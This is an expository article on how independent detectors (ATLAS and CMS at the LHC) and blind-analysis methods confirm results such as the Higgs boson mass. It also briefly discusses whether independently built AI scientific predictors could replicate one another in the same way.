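# Independent detectors at one-of-a-kind instruments, and whether separately built scientific predictors could replicate one another

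## What counts as replication when only one machine exists?

Replication means checking a scientific result by obtaining it again, from new observations or with separately built equipment. In most laboratory sciences, another group can buy similar equipment and try. Physicists who work at the highest particle energies cannot, because there is only one Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They built two large detectors on it, ATLAS and CMS, put separate teams in charge of them, and treat agreement between the two as confirmation. Scientists could in principle do the same with AI models that predict experimental results, such as the shape into which a protein folds, by building two models separately and checking whether they agree. In both cases, how strongly agreement supports a result depends on which mistakes the two could share.

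### The collider and its detectors

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and brings them together head-on, turning part of the collision energy into new particles. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets in a tunnel 100 metres below the Franco-Swiss border near Geneva, according to a page of the same name from CERN, the European laboratory that runs it. Its protons collide at 13.6 teraelectronvolts (TeV), the highest energy any laboratory has reached.

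A detector is the instrument that surrounds a collision point and records what flies out. The inner layers track charged particles as they bend in a magnetic field, which gives their momentum. Further out, dense layers called calorimeters measure the energy that particles leave behind, and the outermost layer detects muons, heavier relatives of the electron that pass through nearly everything else. The heaviest particles decay long before they reach these layers, so physicists infer them from the particles they decay into. They calculate what mass a parent particle would have had in each collision, plot the results, and look for a peak. Only a tiny fraction of collisions is available for this analysis. Junk and Lyons (2021), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, put the collision rate at about a billion a second in each of the two big detectors, of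 which the electronics can store up to a thousand, and the rest are permanently lost.

Nobody else can repeat an LHC measurement. Scientists began thinking about the machine in the early 1980s, CERN's council approved it in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. CERN puts its own construction costs at 4.3 billion Swiss francs. The Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, reached about 2 TeV and closed in 2011. Even CERN cannot produce new collisions for now, because it switched the LHC off for an upgrade on 29 June 2026 and plans to start the rebuilt machine in 2030.

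### Reproduction and replication

Different sciences use "reproduction" and "replication" in contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) tried to standardize the terms, and Junk and Lyons follow its definitions. Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data. For example, a new graduate student in a particle physics group often starts by rerunning a predecessor's analysis with the same data and software to check that the result matches. Replication means getting a compatible result from new data, or from a separately built instrument or model, as when a second detector records its own collisions and the data show a peak at the same mass. Particle physicists mostly call this "independent confirmation", since to them a replica is an identical copy of a dataset.

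Two measurements never agree exactly, so physicists call them compatible if they differ by no more than their uncertainties allow. For the same reason, the National Academies treat replication as a matter of degree. An experiment with a very large uncertainty will be compatible with almost any other result, so its agreement gives little support to that result.

### Statistical and systematic error

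The error of a measurement is the difference between the measured value and the true value. Nobody knows its size, so physicists publish an uncertainty, their estimate of how large the error might be.

Statistical error comes from the chance make-up of a finite sample, and it shrinks as a percentage of the count as more data are collected. Suppose that a process yields 100 events in an average year. The count will typically vary by about 10 either way, or 10 per cent, because the typical variation of such a count is the square root of its average. With a hundred times as much data, the average is 10,000 and the typical variation is 100, or 1 per cent.

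Systematic error comes from the instrument, the method or an assumption. Suppose that a calorimeter reads every energy 1 per cent too high. A particle with a mass of 125 GeV will then appear to have a mass of 126.25 GeV in every year's data. Physics papers usually quote statistical and systematic uncertainties separately, so that readers can judge whether a longer run would help. Junk and Lyons point out that in practice, because physicists use some of the data to calibrate the instrument, systematic uncertainty also tends to shrink as data accumulate, though more slowly. Junk and Lyons worry most about sources of error that the experimenters overlooked or wrongly dismissed, since the published uncertainties don't include them.

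### What five sigma means

Physicists searching for a new particle first calculate the background, the number of events that known processes should produce on their own, and then count the events they observe. The p-value is the probability that background alone would give an excess at least as large as the one they see. They can express this probability more conveniently in standard deviations, or sigma. If the background is 10,000 events, one sigma is 100 events. A count of 10,300 is a three-sigma excess, and chance would produce one at least that large about once in 740 tries. A count of 10,500 is a five-sigma excess, with a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. By convention, physicists call a three-sigma excess "evidence" and a five-sigma excess a "discovery".

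Physicists calculate the p-value by assuming that the new particle does not exist, so it cannot be the probability that the particle does not exist, although it is easy to misread it that way.

Junk and Lyons call the choice of five sigma arbitrary, but they give reasons for a threshold near it. Effects of three and four sigma have often disappeared when more data came in. Rival teams need a shared standard, because otherwise the credit goes to the team with the lowest one. Physicists also look in many places at once, which makes a chance excess more likely, a problem they call the look-elsewhere effect. Across a hundred separate mass ranges, the chance of a three-sigma excess somewhere is about one in eight, even if there is nothing to find.

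A five-sigma result in effect rules out a fluke, but it can still come from a systematic error. Suppose the true background is 10,500 events, but a mistake in the simulation leads the team to expect 10,000. The team will see a five-sigma excess with no new particle present. With a hundred times the data, it will expect 1,000,000 events and find 1,050,000. One sigma is then 1,000 events, so the false discovery will grow to fifty sigma. A second experiment can help expose such an error if it does not make the same mistake.

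### Independent errors

Two errors are independent if, once the truth is given, knowing one tells nothing about the other. In symbols, with T for the true value and e₁ and e₂ for the two errors,

P(e₁, e₂ | T) = P(e₁ | T) × P(e₂ | T).

Two thermometers from the same faulty batch each read two degrees high, so in a 20-degree room both show 22. Anyone who learns the first one's error can guess the second's, even if two strangers bought them in different shops. A hundred thermometers from that batch would still average 22. If one of the pair is instead an electronic thermometer from another maker, with no fault in common, knowing one error no longer helps to guess the other, and agreement between the two gives some evidence of the room's temperature.

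The condition "once the truth is given" is needed because the readings of two good thermometers rise and fall together as they follow the same temperature. Only their errors have to be unrelated. Errors that tend to occur together, usually because of a shared cause, are called correlated. Junk and Lyons warn that replications in particle physics often have correlated errors even when the data, the apparatus and the people are all different.

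### Four grades of repetition for an instrument

The easiest check on a collider result is a second analysis by the same team. This can catch programming slips and undocumented steps, but not errors introduced before the analysis begins. In a large collaboration, for example, one working group calibrates the electron energies and everyone else uses its numbers. This makes it harder for people to nudge a calibration towards the result they hope for, but any mistake in those numbers enters every analysis that depends on them, including the second one.

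A second team can analyze the same data from scratch, which has become easier since CERN began opening some of its datasets to outsiders. New people bring other methods and have not spent years repeating the same arguments. But they inherit the events that the electronics kept, usually the calibrations, and any fluctuation in the sample. If the data contain a chance excess, every competent analyst will find it, so physicists do not call such a check independent. If the two teams disagree, the second may be the one that is wrong, since outsiders can easily forget a correction that insiders apply by habit.

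Running the same detector for longer exposes statistical fluctuations and can also expose weak statistical methods. In the early 2000s, several experiments reported a particle called the Θ⁺. At least one of them ran again with the same reaction, the same beam energy and far more events, and failed to confirm its own result. If a fault in the detector had caused the original signal, though, the longer run would have reproduced it.

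To replicate a result from a one-of-a-kind collider, physicists need a second detector on the same beam. It records its own collisions with its own hardware, calibrations and software, so it can reveal a fluke or an instrumental fault in the first. Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, give an example from the Tevatron, where they both worked on DØ, the second of its two detectors. They are arguing for second detectors, but this example counts against their own. In 2008 DØ reported a particle called the Ω_b with a mass of 6165 MeV and an uncertainty below 20 MeV. A year later CDF, the other detector, found a mass of 6054 MeV with an uncertainty below 10 MeV. The gap showed that something was wrong, but not with which result. A later measurement by a detector at the LHC agreed with CDF's, and the DØ team, which never found its mistake,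 conceded that people should disregard its observation.

*Designing for Reproducibility* (2019), a study of research practice at CERN, reports that the LHC collaborations, especially ATLAS and CMS, mostly work independently so that they can verify findings. The two teams can still share errors that come from outside their detectors. If CERN had the beam energy wrong, both would compare their counts with predictions for the wrong energy. Both also rely on theoretical calculations, and Junk and Lyons note that even when several groups of theorists agree on a prediction, the true value may lie outside the range they cover.

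A second facility removes the shared beam. At HERA, a collider in Hamburg, two detectors on the same beam both saw more events than expected at the edge of their reach. Some theorists suggested leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that would link the two main families of matter. The Tevatron, with different beams, could look for leptoquarks directly. Its two teams found none and together excluded the simplest kind at masses below 242 GeV, as Grannis and Montgomery recount. This tested the explanation without repeating the HERA measurement, and a different machine can often do no more than that. BaBar and Belle, two experiments with similar aims at separate colliders in California and Japan, were a closer match. Even a second facility does not remove errors in the theory or simulation methods that the whole field uses.

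No other facility reaches the LHC's energy, so the best available check on an LHC result is a second detector on the same machine. CERN calls two independently designed detectors "vital for cross-confirmation" of any discovery.

### The same grades for a predictor

A scientific predictor is a trained model that outputs predictions about nature and takes no actions. One kind takes the chemical sequence of a protein and returns the positions of its atoms; another takes an arrangement of atoms and returns the forces on them. A model may have many millions of internal numbers, which training usually sets at random and then adjusts until the outputs match known results. These training data play roughly the same role for a predictor as the beam does for a detector. A predictor also allows four grades of repetition.

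| Repetition of the predictor | Nearest repetition of an instrument | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the same trained model again | Second analysis by the same team | The luck of one draw, if the model generates answers partly at random | Everything the model learned wrongly |
| Retrain the same design from a new random start | Second team on the same data | Accidents of one training run | Faults in the design, the code and the data |
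| Other people rebuild the model and train it on the same data | Second detector on the same beam | The first team's programming mistakes and undocumented choices | Mistakes and gaps in the data; faults in any design the builders copied |
| Build a model on other data | Second facility | Mistakes and gaps peculiar to the first dataset | Assumptions and measuring methods common to both datasets |

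Sampling from a model again and retraining it are forms of reproduction. A rebuilt model counts as replication because someone has constructed it separately, but it is less independent of the original than ATLAS and CMS are of each other. The two detectors share a beam but record different collisions, so a chance excess in one gives no reason to expect one in the other. Two models trained on one database learn from the same examples, including any wrong structures that laboratories have deposited, and both have little evidence about any type of protein that is rare in the database. In this respect, the rebuilt model is closer to a second team analyzing the first team's data.

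How far "other data" avoids the problem depends on where the data came from. Two databases with different names may hold measurements that the same laboratories made with the same technique. Both would then contain any fault in the technique, just as the two thermometers shared a fault.

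## How do ATLAS and CMS differ, and what do they share?

The ATLAS and CMS teams can expose each other's mistakes only where they work differently. Their detectors differ in almost every part, but both teams use the same accelerator and interpret their data with much of the same theory and simulation software.

### Four proposals, two detectors

The choice of magnet largely determines the layout of an LHC detector. The magnetic field that bends the tracks of charged particles can come from a solenoid, which is a cylindrical coil whose field runs along its axis, or from a toroid, which is a ring of coils whose field runs in a circle.

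At a conference in Evian in March 1992, four groups presented designs for a general-purpose detector, two with toroids and two with strong solenoids. CERN Courier's *Towards a Higgs boson* (2013) reports that the toroid groups then merged their designs into ATLAS. The solenoid groups applied separately, although everyone understood there was money for only two general-purpose detectors. In June 1993, after seven rounds of review, CERN's committee provisionally chose ATLAS and one of the solenoid designs, CMS. Grannis and Montgomery write that both detectors came out of mergers, but in CERN Courier's more detailed account only ATLAS did.

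The teams submitted technical proposals in December 1994 and won approval in 1996. They received formal permission to build on 1 July 1997, with a ceiling of 475 million Swiss francs on material costs. By then the teams had to choose technologies for each part, and some groups gave up devices they had spent years developing.

### The detectors part by part

Behind the tracker, each detector has two kinds of calorimeter. The electromagnetic calorimeter stops electrons and photons. The hadron calorimeter stops particles made of quarks. These mostly arrive in jets, which are sprays of particles that a single quark or gluon produces. *The ATLAS and CMS detectors at the LHC* (Fournier and Virdee, 2015) gives the precision that each team designed for. The percentages below are derived from its figures and are typical errors on one measurement.

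| Part | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 2-tesla solenoid around the tracker; separate toroids for muons, at about 0.5 tesla in the central part and 1 tesla at the ends | One solenoid, 13 m long and 5.9 m across; 4 tesla by design, 3.8 in use |
| Tracker | 80 million silicon pixels, 6.3 million silicon strips, then gas-filled straws | Silicon throughout: 66 million pixels and 9.3 million strips |
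| Error on a 100 GeV track | 5% | 1.7% |
| Electromagnetic calorimeter | Lead plates in liquid argon, with nearly 200,000 channels | 75,848 crystals of lead tungstate |
| Error on a 60 GeV photon | 1.5% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Hadron calorimeter | Mostly iron and plastic scintillator, outside the solenoid | Mostly brass and plastic scintillator, inside the solenoid |
| Error on a 100 GeV jet | 6% | 12.5% |
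| Muon system | Drift tubes in the toroids' field, mostly in air | Chambers between layers of iron |
| Error on a 1,000 GeV muon | 10% | 7%, with help from the tracker |

CMS uses one magnet for both its tracker and its muon system. The iron outside the coil guides the field back round, so muons bend a second time on their way out. The strong field bends tracks sharply, which helps CMS measure their momentum about three times as precisely as ATLAS does. But the tracker and most of the calorimetry have to fit inside the coil, and Fournier and Virdee say that fitting in a deep enough hadron calorimeter was a challenge. The CMS team recovers some of the lost precision on jets with software that identifies each particle in a jet and uses the tracker's measurement for the charged ones. This brings the error on a 100 GeV jet down to about 9 per cent.

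ATLAS has a weaker field in its tracker than CMS but more room for calorimeters. Its toroids also let the team measure muons without the tracker, and in air, which deflects them far less than iron does. But the path of a 1,000 GeV muon bows by only half a millimetre. To measure its momentum to 10 per cent, the team must locate each point on the path to within 50 micrometres, in a magnet 25 metres long. It uses a laser system to track the chambers' positions.

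The two trackers involve a similar trade-off. The straws in ATLAS are less precise than silicon, but they add many points to each track and help distinguish electrons from other particles. A broken wire also disables only one straw. The CMS tracker records fewer points per track, but each is more precise. Grannis and Montgomery note that nobody had built an all-silicon tracker for such an experiment before, and that each layer of silicon slightly deflects the particles passing through it.

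In the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter, crystals both absorb a photon and emit the light used to measure its energy, so little of the energy goes unmeasured. In the ATLAS calorimeter, lead absorbs much of the energy and liquid argon samples only the rest, which makes the measurement less precise. But the ATLAS calorimeter has several layers in depth, which show roughly what direction a photon came from. Radiation also does little harm to liquid argon but gradually clouds the CMS crystals.

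### Two photons from a Higgs boson

The Higgs boson decays into two photons only 0.23 per cent of the time, but these decays give one of the two best measurements of its mass. Physicists calculate the mass from the photons' energies, E₁ and E₂, and the angle θ between them:

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)).

Because of the square root, an error of 1 per cent in one energy changes the mass by half a per cent. If both energies have independent errors of 1 per cent, the typical error in the mass is about 0.7 per cent.

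Fournier and Virdee estimate that CMS measured the energy of such photons to about 1 per cent in the LHC's first years. If the angle were known exactly, the calculated masses would spread by about 0.9 GeV around the true one. For ATLAS they give a mass spread of about 1.3 per cent, or 1.6 GeV. *Combined measurement of the Higgs boson mass* (2023) reports a spread of 1.1 to 2.0 GeV in later ATLAS data, depending on the class of event. The spread matters because ordinary photon pairs far outnumber those from Higgs bosons, and a peak half as wide would have about half as much background under it. In ATLAS, the mass range expected to contain 90 per cent of the Higgs decays holds about 5,700 of those decays and 129,000 background pairs.

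CMS loses some of its advantage when it comes to measuring the angle between the photons, which depends on where they started. Twenty or more pairs of protons can collide at once, spread over several centimetres of the beam line, and most photons leave no track. The ATLAS team can pick the right collision using the photon directions measured by its layered calorimeter. The CMS team has to infer the collision point from the other particles in the event, and in simulations its estimate is within 10 millimetres of the true position 79 per cent of the time.

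The ATLAS Collaboration (2023) measured a Higgs boson mass of 125.17 ± 0.14 GeV in *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass with H → γγ decays*. The CMS Collaboration (2026) measured 125.13 ± 0.15 GeV in *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel*. The statistical uncertainties were nearly equal, at 0.11 GeV for ATLAS and 0.10 GeV for CMS, partly because ATLAS kept more Higgs decays. CMS had the larger systematic uncertainty, at 0.12 GeV compared with 0.09 GeV for ATLAS.

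Most of that systematic uncertainty comes from calibrating the calorimeters. Both teams start with electrons from decays of the Z boson, whose mass is known, and then have to apply the calibration to photons. This is difficult in CMS because radiation damages mainly the front of each crystal. Photons deposit their energy about 7 millimetres deeper than electrons, so the damage affects the two differently. The CMS team corrected for this with a simulation, then checked the result against real photons from Z decays into two muons and a photon. Some photon energies were still as much as 1 per cent too high. The small number of these rare decays is now the largest source of systematic uncertainty in the CMS mass.

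The ATLAS calorimeter has no crystals that can cloud over, as those in CMS can, and its largest systematic uncertainty comes from the electron calibration. Because the two calorimeters have such different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that neither has an undetected fault that shifts its measurements by more than a few tenths of a GeV.

### How the teams stay apart

Each team has its own software for reconstructing and analyzing collisions, and reviews its own results before publishing them. In CERN's *The long hunt for the Higgs boson*, a physicist who joined ATLAS at its beginnings in the late 1980s writes that the two experiments worked "somewhat secretly" from each other in the years before the discovery. Hundreds of people attended the most important approval meetings, and editorial boards inside each collaboration questioned the analysts at length. He recalls that in 2011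 a few small groups, perhaps without realizing it, adjusted their selections in ways that enlarged a chance excess, and that internal procedures contained the problem. He also thinks the competitive pressure between the experiments has been too high.

The teams work separately and often solve the same problem in different ways, so a flaw in one method need not affect the other. To measure the Higgs mass, both had to choose a curve for the background under the peak. The ATLAS team tested candidate curves on simulated and control data, picked one for each class of event, and counted the possible bias as a systematic uncertainty. The CMS team kept several families of curves and chose among them in the final fit, which included the effect of that choice in the statistical uncertainty.

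Grannis and Montgomery suggest that this independence in methods may be the greatest benefit of having two experiments, even more important than the differences in hardware. They also point out that once a team publishes a good method, others adopt it, so the two experiments' methods tend to grow more alike.

### What both teams depend on

Some shared sources of error matter for one measurement but hardly for another. For example, a wrong value for the beam energy would not affect the measured Higgs mass, which both teams calculate from the photons alone, but it would lead them to expect the wrong number of Higgs bosons.

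To predict that number, they also need the luminosity, a measure of how many proton collisions the beams could have produced. Each team measures it with its own instruments, but both calibrate them with van der Meer scans, in which operators sweep one beam across the other while the teams record how the collision rate changes. Both also rely on the accelerator's measurements of how many protons are in each beam. ATLAS reports an uncertainty of just under 1 per cent in its luminosity for 2015 to 2018.

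The expected number depends on theory too. Theorists calculate how likely a process is, called its cross-section, from how the proton's momentum is divided among quarks and gluons. Groups of physicists derive this division from the data of many experiments, and both teams use the results. The CMS Collaboration found 0.95 times as many Higgs decays into two photons as theory predicts, with an uncertainty of about 0.09. If the prediction were 5 per cent too high, both teams would tend to find 5 per cent fewer Higgs bosons than predicted, and their agreement would not show whether the data or the theory was wrong.

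Both teams use two kinds of simulation software. Event generators simulate the particles that emerge from a collision, and a program called Geant4 then simulates their passage through the detector. Each team supplies a description of its own detector, but the Geant4 code for how particles interact with matter is the same. The teams' event generators overlap only in part. For most of its simulated Higgs bosons, ATLAS uses a generator called Powheg where CMS uses MadGraph, but both then use Pythia to simulate the rest of the collision. ATLAS also replaced part of the Pythia simulation with an alternative program, Herwig, to see how much the result changed.

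Both published masses are probably slightly too low because of a shared error that comparing them cannot reveal. Photon pairs from Higgs bosons interfere quantum-mechanically with ordinary photon pairs, which slightly shifts the peak. Both teams estimated the shift with the same generator, Sherpa, and got almost the same result, 0.026 GeV for ATLAS and 0.027 GeV for CMS. They included the shift in their uncertainties instead of correcting their masses for it. According to the ATLAS Collaboration, a correction would raise its mass, and the same physics should raise the CMS mass too. Decays into four electrons or muons have no photon-pair background to interfere with, but the latest masses from those decays have uncertainties of 0.12 GeV or more, too large to test such a small shift.

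Both teams also use the accepted mass of the Z boson in their calibration. If that value were 0.1 per cent too high, both would measure a Higgs mass about 0.125 GeV too high. They have to allow for such common uncertainties when they combine their results.

Finally, physicists in both teams learn from the same textbooks and often in the same university departments. Both teams used the same general statistical method to fit the two masses. A widespread misconception in the field could therefore enter both analyses without contact between the teams.

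| Source of error | Shared or separate | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance make-up of the data | Separate | The other detector; a longer run |
| Faults in magnets, tracker, calorimeters or muon chambers | Separate | The other detector; particles of known mass |
| Reconstruction software and choice of events | Mostly separate | The other team's analysis |
| Accepted mass of the Z boson | Shared | Measurements at electron–positron colliders |
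| Beam energy | Shared | A second way of measuring it at the accelerator |
| Luminosity | Separate instruments, shared calibration method | Counting a process with a well-known rate |
| Geant4 | Shared code, separate detector descriptions | Test beams of known particles; real decays such as Z to two muons and a photon |
| Event generators | Partly shared | A generator that uses a different method |
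| The proton's internal structure | Shared | Data from other kinds of collider |
| Theoretical cross-sections | Shared | A separate or more exact calculation |
| Training and statistical methods | Shared | Outside specialists; simulated data with a known answer |

### Why not build two copies?

Building one detector twice would save much design work. Two identical detectors with rival teams could still expose chance excesses, faulty parts and many analysis mistakes. They would be much worse at exposing a weakness in the design, since both would have it.

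If ATLAS had used crystals as CMS does, both teams might have made the same error. In an earlier measurement, from 2016 data, the CMS team relied on simulation alone to carry the calibration from electrons to photons, and crystal damage was the main source of systematic uncertainty. That measurement gave a mass of 125.78 GeV. The new figure of 125.13 GeV comes from the 2016 data and two more years of data, with a better calibration. Chance may explain part of the change. But an ATLAS team working with crystals might well have made the same correction with a similar simulation. Any error in that simulation would have moved both masses in the same direction, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm a wrong result.

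Using different technologies also reduced the risk of building untried detectors. Fournier and Virdee recall that at first no available calorimeter technology was precise, finely divided, fast and resistant to radiation all at once. Research groups worked on crystals and liquid argon in parallel, and both succeeded. If one technology had failed in use, the detector with the other could have carried on. The variety did not reduce performance much, since Grannis and Montgomery find that the two detectors largely match each other in the physics they can do.

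The main drawback is that one detector may make a measurement that the other cannot check. At the Tevatron, the DØ team could reverse both its magnetic fields to cancel some false differences between positive and negative muons. It then reported a difference that disagreed with theory by 3.9 sigma. The CDF team could not cancel the false differences this way, so it could neither confirm nor refute the result, which was still unsettled when Grannis and Montgomery wrote in 2023.

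## How did blind analysis and two separate teams confirm the Higgs boson?

ATLAS and CMS physicists usually know what value to expect from theory or earlier experiments. If each team keeps correcting its analysis until it gets that value, the two can agree on a wrong result even when their detectors share no faults. Physicists guard against this with blind analysis, in which they settle on a method before they can see its result.

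### How expectations affect results

Physicists select events with cuts, which are requirements such as a minimum energy for each photon. Often a range of cut values would work about equally well, but the result shifts slightly by chance from one value to the next. Analysts who can see the result while choosing cuts may unintentionally pick the ones that favour the answer they hope for.

In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2005), Klein and Roodman calculated how little tuning it takes to create a false signal. Suppose 2,500 background events go through ten cuts, each of which should keep 90 per cent of the events that reach it, so that about 872 should survive. If tuning makes each cut keep 1 per cent more events than it should, about 963 survive, and the extra 91 look like a three-sigma excess. Klein and Roodman concede that a bias this large is hard to reach unless the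 analysts work at it or start from a lucky fluctuation.

Expectations also influence when people stop looking for mistakes. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the usual pattern, in which an experimenter who gets a surprising value looks for bugs and fixes them until the value agrees with theory or with other experiments. Any remaining bug that pushes the result towards the expected value then goes uncorrected. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in the field.

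If this bias is common, new measurements should tend to be closer to previously published values than to the values physicists accept today. The speed of light is the classic suspected example. Four measurements from the 1930s, made with different techniques, were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in four more modern quantities: the lifetimes of the neutron and of a short-lived kaon, the mass of a particle called the Λ, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared about 83 measurements with the average at the time each was made and with the 2004 average.

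They used chi-squared, which is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the average, with each distance in units of that measurement's uncertainty. For 83 measurements with correct uncertainties, it should be about 83. It was 131.2 for the earlier averages and 249.7 for the final ones, so a typical measurement was about 1.3 sigma from the earlier average and 1.7 sigma from the final one.

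Klein and Roodman acknowledge that this is weak evidence of bias. They chose the four quantities themselves and call the effect "not striking". The same pattern would appear if several experiments had used a technique with an unnoticed fault, or if all of them had lacked a correction that physicists worked out later.

Results can also agree too well. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, by Roodman, gives the example of a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of two kinds of B meson. Their chi-squared was 4.5, where about 13 would be normal, and agreement that close occurs by chance only 1.5 per cent of the time. No single measurement looked wrong. The agreement may partly reflect what each team knew about the others, which is a problem for anyone relying on two experiments to check each other.

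### Hiding the signal region

When physicists search for a rare decay, they can hide the part of the data where it would appear. Klein and Roodman trace the modern use of this method to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York around 1990. The team was looking for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron, which the accepted theory did not predict. In such a decay, the muon and electron would together have the mass of the kaon and almost no sideways momentum. On a plot of those two quantities, the signal would fall in a small, predictable area.

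The method has four steps:

1. Draw a box around that area, somewhat larger than the signal needs, and hide every event inside it.
2. Choose the cuts using simulated decays and the real events outside the box.
3. Use the events outside to predict how much background the box should contain.
4. Open the box and count.

The E791 team found its box empty and published an upper limit on how often the decay can occur.

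After opening the box, a team may also find events that are obviously junk, from a source that nobody had thought of. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives an unwritten rule that a team should change nothing at this stage unless people would think it stupid not to. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate arrived at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Klein and Roodman are more relaxed. They see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, but they want the paper to state which cuts the team added after opening the box.

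### Adding a secret offset

A box doesn't help much when millions of events contribute to the quantity being measured, so physicists can hide the answer instead. In 1932 Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly, and didn't measure it accurately until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

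KTeV, an experiment on kaons, did this in software. Its team wanted to measure a very small difference between matter and antimatter. Two earlier experiments disagreed about its size, and theorists' estimates ran from a few ten-thousandths to about fifteen. The fitting program showed the analysts only

hidden value = s × fitted value + C,

where the computer had secretly chosen s as either +1 or −1 and C as a random number.

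Suppose the fitted value is 20, in units of one ten-thousandth, and the computer has chosen s = −1 and C = 35. The screen shows 15. The analysts then correct a calibration, which raises the fitted value to 24, and the screen shows 11. They learn that the correction changes the result by 4 units, which they need to know to estimate their uncertainty. But they can't tell whether it moved the result up or down, or closer to what they expected. When they have finished, they reveal s and C and recover the fitted value: (11 − 35)/(−1) = 24.

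The KTeV team drew C from a bell curve with a width of about 60 units, wide enough to cover all earlier results and predictions. The team had to reveal s early to finish evaluating its systematic errors, but kept C secret until a week before announcing the result.

Secret offsets can also keep two groups in one experiment from influencing each other. Each group starts with its own offset, so they can't learn anything by comparing numbers. Later both switch to a common offset, which lets them check whether they agree while the answer stays hidden. In a measurement of the muon's magnetism at Brookhaven, one group measured the muons and another measured the magnetic field around them, each with its own offset, so neither could work out the answer alone.

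### Injecting false signals

A third method is to add false signals to the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured neutrinos from the Sun by counting neutrons in a tank of heavy water. To keep its first measurement from influencing its second, the team let in an unknown number of neutrons from cosmic rays, which look almost the same as those produced by solar neutrinos. It also removed an unknown fraction of all events, between 20 and 40 per cent. After reversing both changes, the team found 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. Its first measurement had given 5.09 million, a difference well within the uncertainties.

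LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, was built to find gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that nobody had yet detected directly. To test whether its scientists could recognize a discovery, the analysts agreed to let a few colleagues secretly inject false signals into the detectors, or inject none, and seal the details in an envelope.

On 16 September 2010, a fake signal planted to test the analysts appeared strongly in both LIGO detectors and more weakly in Virgo, a detector in Italy. It looked like two black holes merging and seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the analysts, who didn't know it was fake, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000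 years. They asked astronomers to look for an afterglow, searched for faults that could affect distant detectors at the same moment, and wrote a discovery paper. They voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce, then learned the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope in front of some 300 colleagues.

The analysts' results differed in two details from what the injection team had intended to simulate, which was a neutron star and a black hole, far from Canis Major. Within hours, people traced both discrepancies to the injection team's old software, which contained an outdated model of the signal and a sign error for one detector. Once these were taken into account, the analysis recovered the right values.

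LIGO's analysts could see all their data but didn't know whether the signal was real. A talk by LIGO (2017) describes how those who hoped for a Nobel Prize had to consider that the signal might be a test, while those who assumed it was a test had to consider that it might be real.

Injections need careful records. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, searched LIGO data from 2007 with a newer program and found what looked like two neutron stars merging. They estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in a billion years. The signal turned out to be an injection missing from the official list.

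### What blinding cannot do

Blinding prevents only the bias that comes from knowing the result. It does not remove errors from a miscalibrated calorimeter or from a theoretical calculation that both ATLAS and CMS use. Physicists can easily combine blinding with a second analysis. Klein and Roodman consider blinding the more direct protection against bias, but they regard a second analysis as a powerful way to find errors.

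Blinding can also delay a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who had searched for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had set a limit of about one in a million, so his team concentrated on reducing backgrounds. Then he heard that CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand. He changed one setting and found the decay in his own data. He said he could have seen it "on the first day".

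New particles are especially hard to search for blind because analysts don't know the particle's mass, so they can't tell which region of the data to hide. Klein and Roodman suggest tuning the analysis on a small part of the data and applying it unchanged to the rest. A cut that happened to enlarge a chance excess in the first part should have no such effect in the second.

All these methods depend on trust. Junk and Lyons point out that in a large collaboration, one group's calibration data may include the events that another group has agreed not to look at. In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) argues that physicists apply blinding inconsistently when they search for new physics, and that their papers often don't explain how strict the blinding was.

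### The hints of December 2011

The mass of the Higgs boson was still unknown in 2011, so neither team had one obvious region to hide. Both searched masses from about 110 to 600 GeV. On 13 December 2011, they presented their results at CERN. ATLAS had a 3.6-sigma excess near 126 GeV, and CMS had a 2.6-sigma excess near 124 GeV. Between them, they had ruled out most other masses.

Neither figure allowed for the number of places in which the teams had looked. Physicists call the chance of an excess at one particular mass the local p-value, and the chance of one at least as strong anywhere in the range the global p-value. If a search covers N separate places,

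global p = 1 − (1 − local p)ᴺ,

which is close to N times the local p-value when that product is small. A detector cannot distinguish two masses that are very close together, so N depends on how sharply it measures mass as well as on the width of the range.

The local p-value for ATLAS was about one in 6,300. Its global p-value was about one in 93 (2.3 sigma), as if the team had looked in 67 separate places. For CMS, the p-value rose from about one in 215 at one mass to more than one in four (only 0.6 sigma) across the whole range. Over only the range from 110 to 145 GeV, the global significance for CMS was 1.9 sigma.

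Neither hint was convincing alone, but together they were harder to dismiss. Once ATLAS had pointed to 126 GeV, the CMS result could be judged by how likely an excess was to appear nearby by chance. If an excess in any of three neighbouring places counted as a match, the chance of a 2.6-sigma excess in one of them was about one in 70, compared with one in four for the whole range. The teams were still right not to claim a discovery, since four years later both saw an excess near 750 GeV that disappeared with more data.

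### Hiding and opening the 2012 data

Both teams knew from the hints which region of the data to hide from themselves. In 2012 the LHC ran at 8 TeV instead of 7, and the CMS team hid the new data in the region where a Higgs boson might appear. The team wrote in its discovery paper that it had fixed and formally approved its selection criteria before looking there. It looked in mid-June, about three weeks before the announcement.

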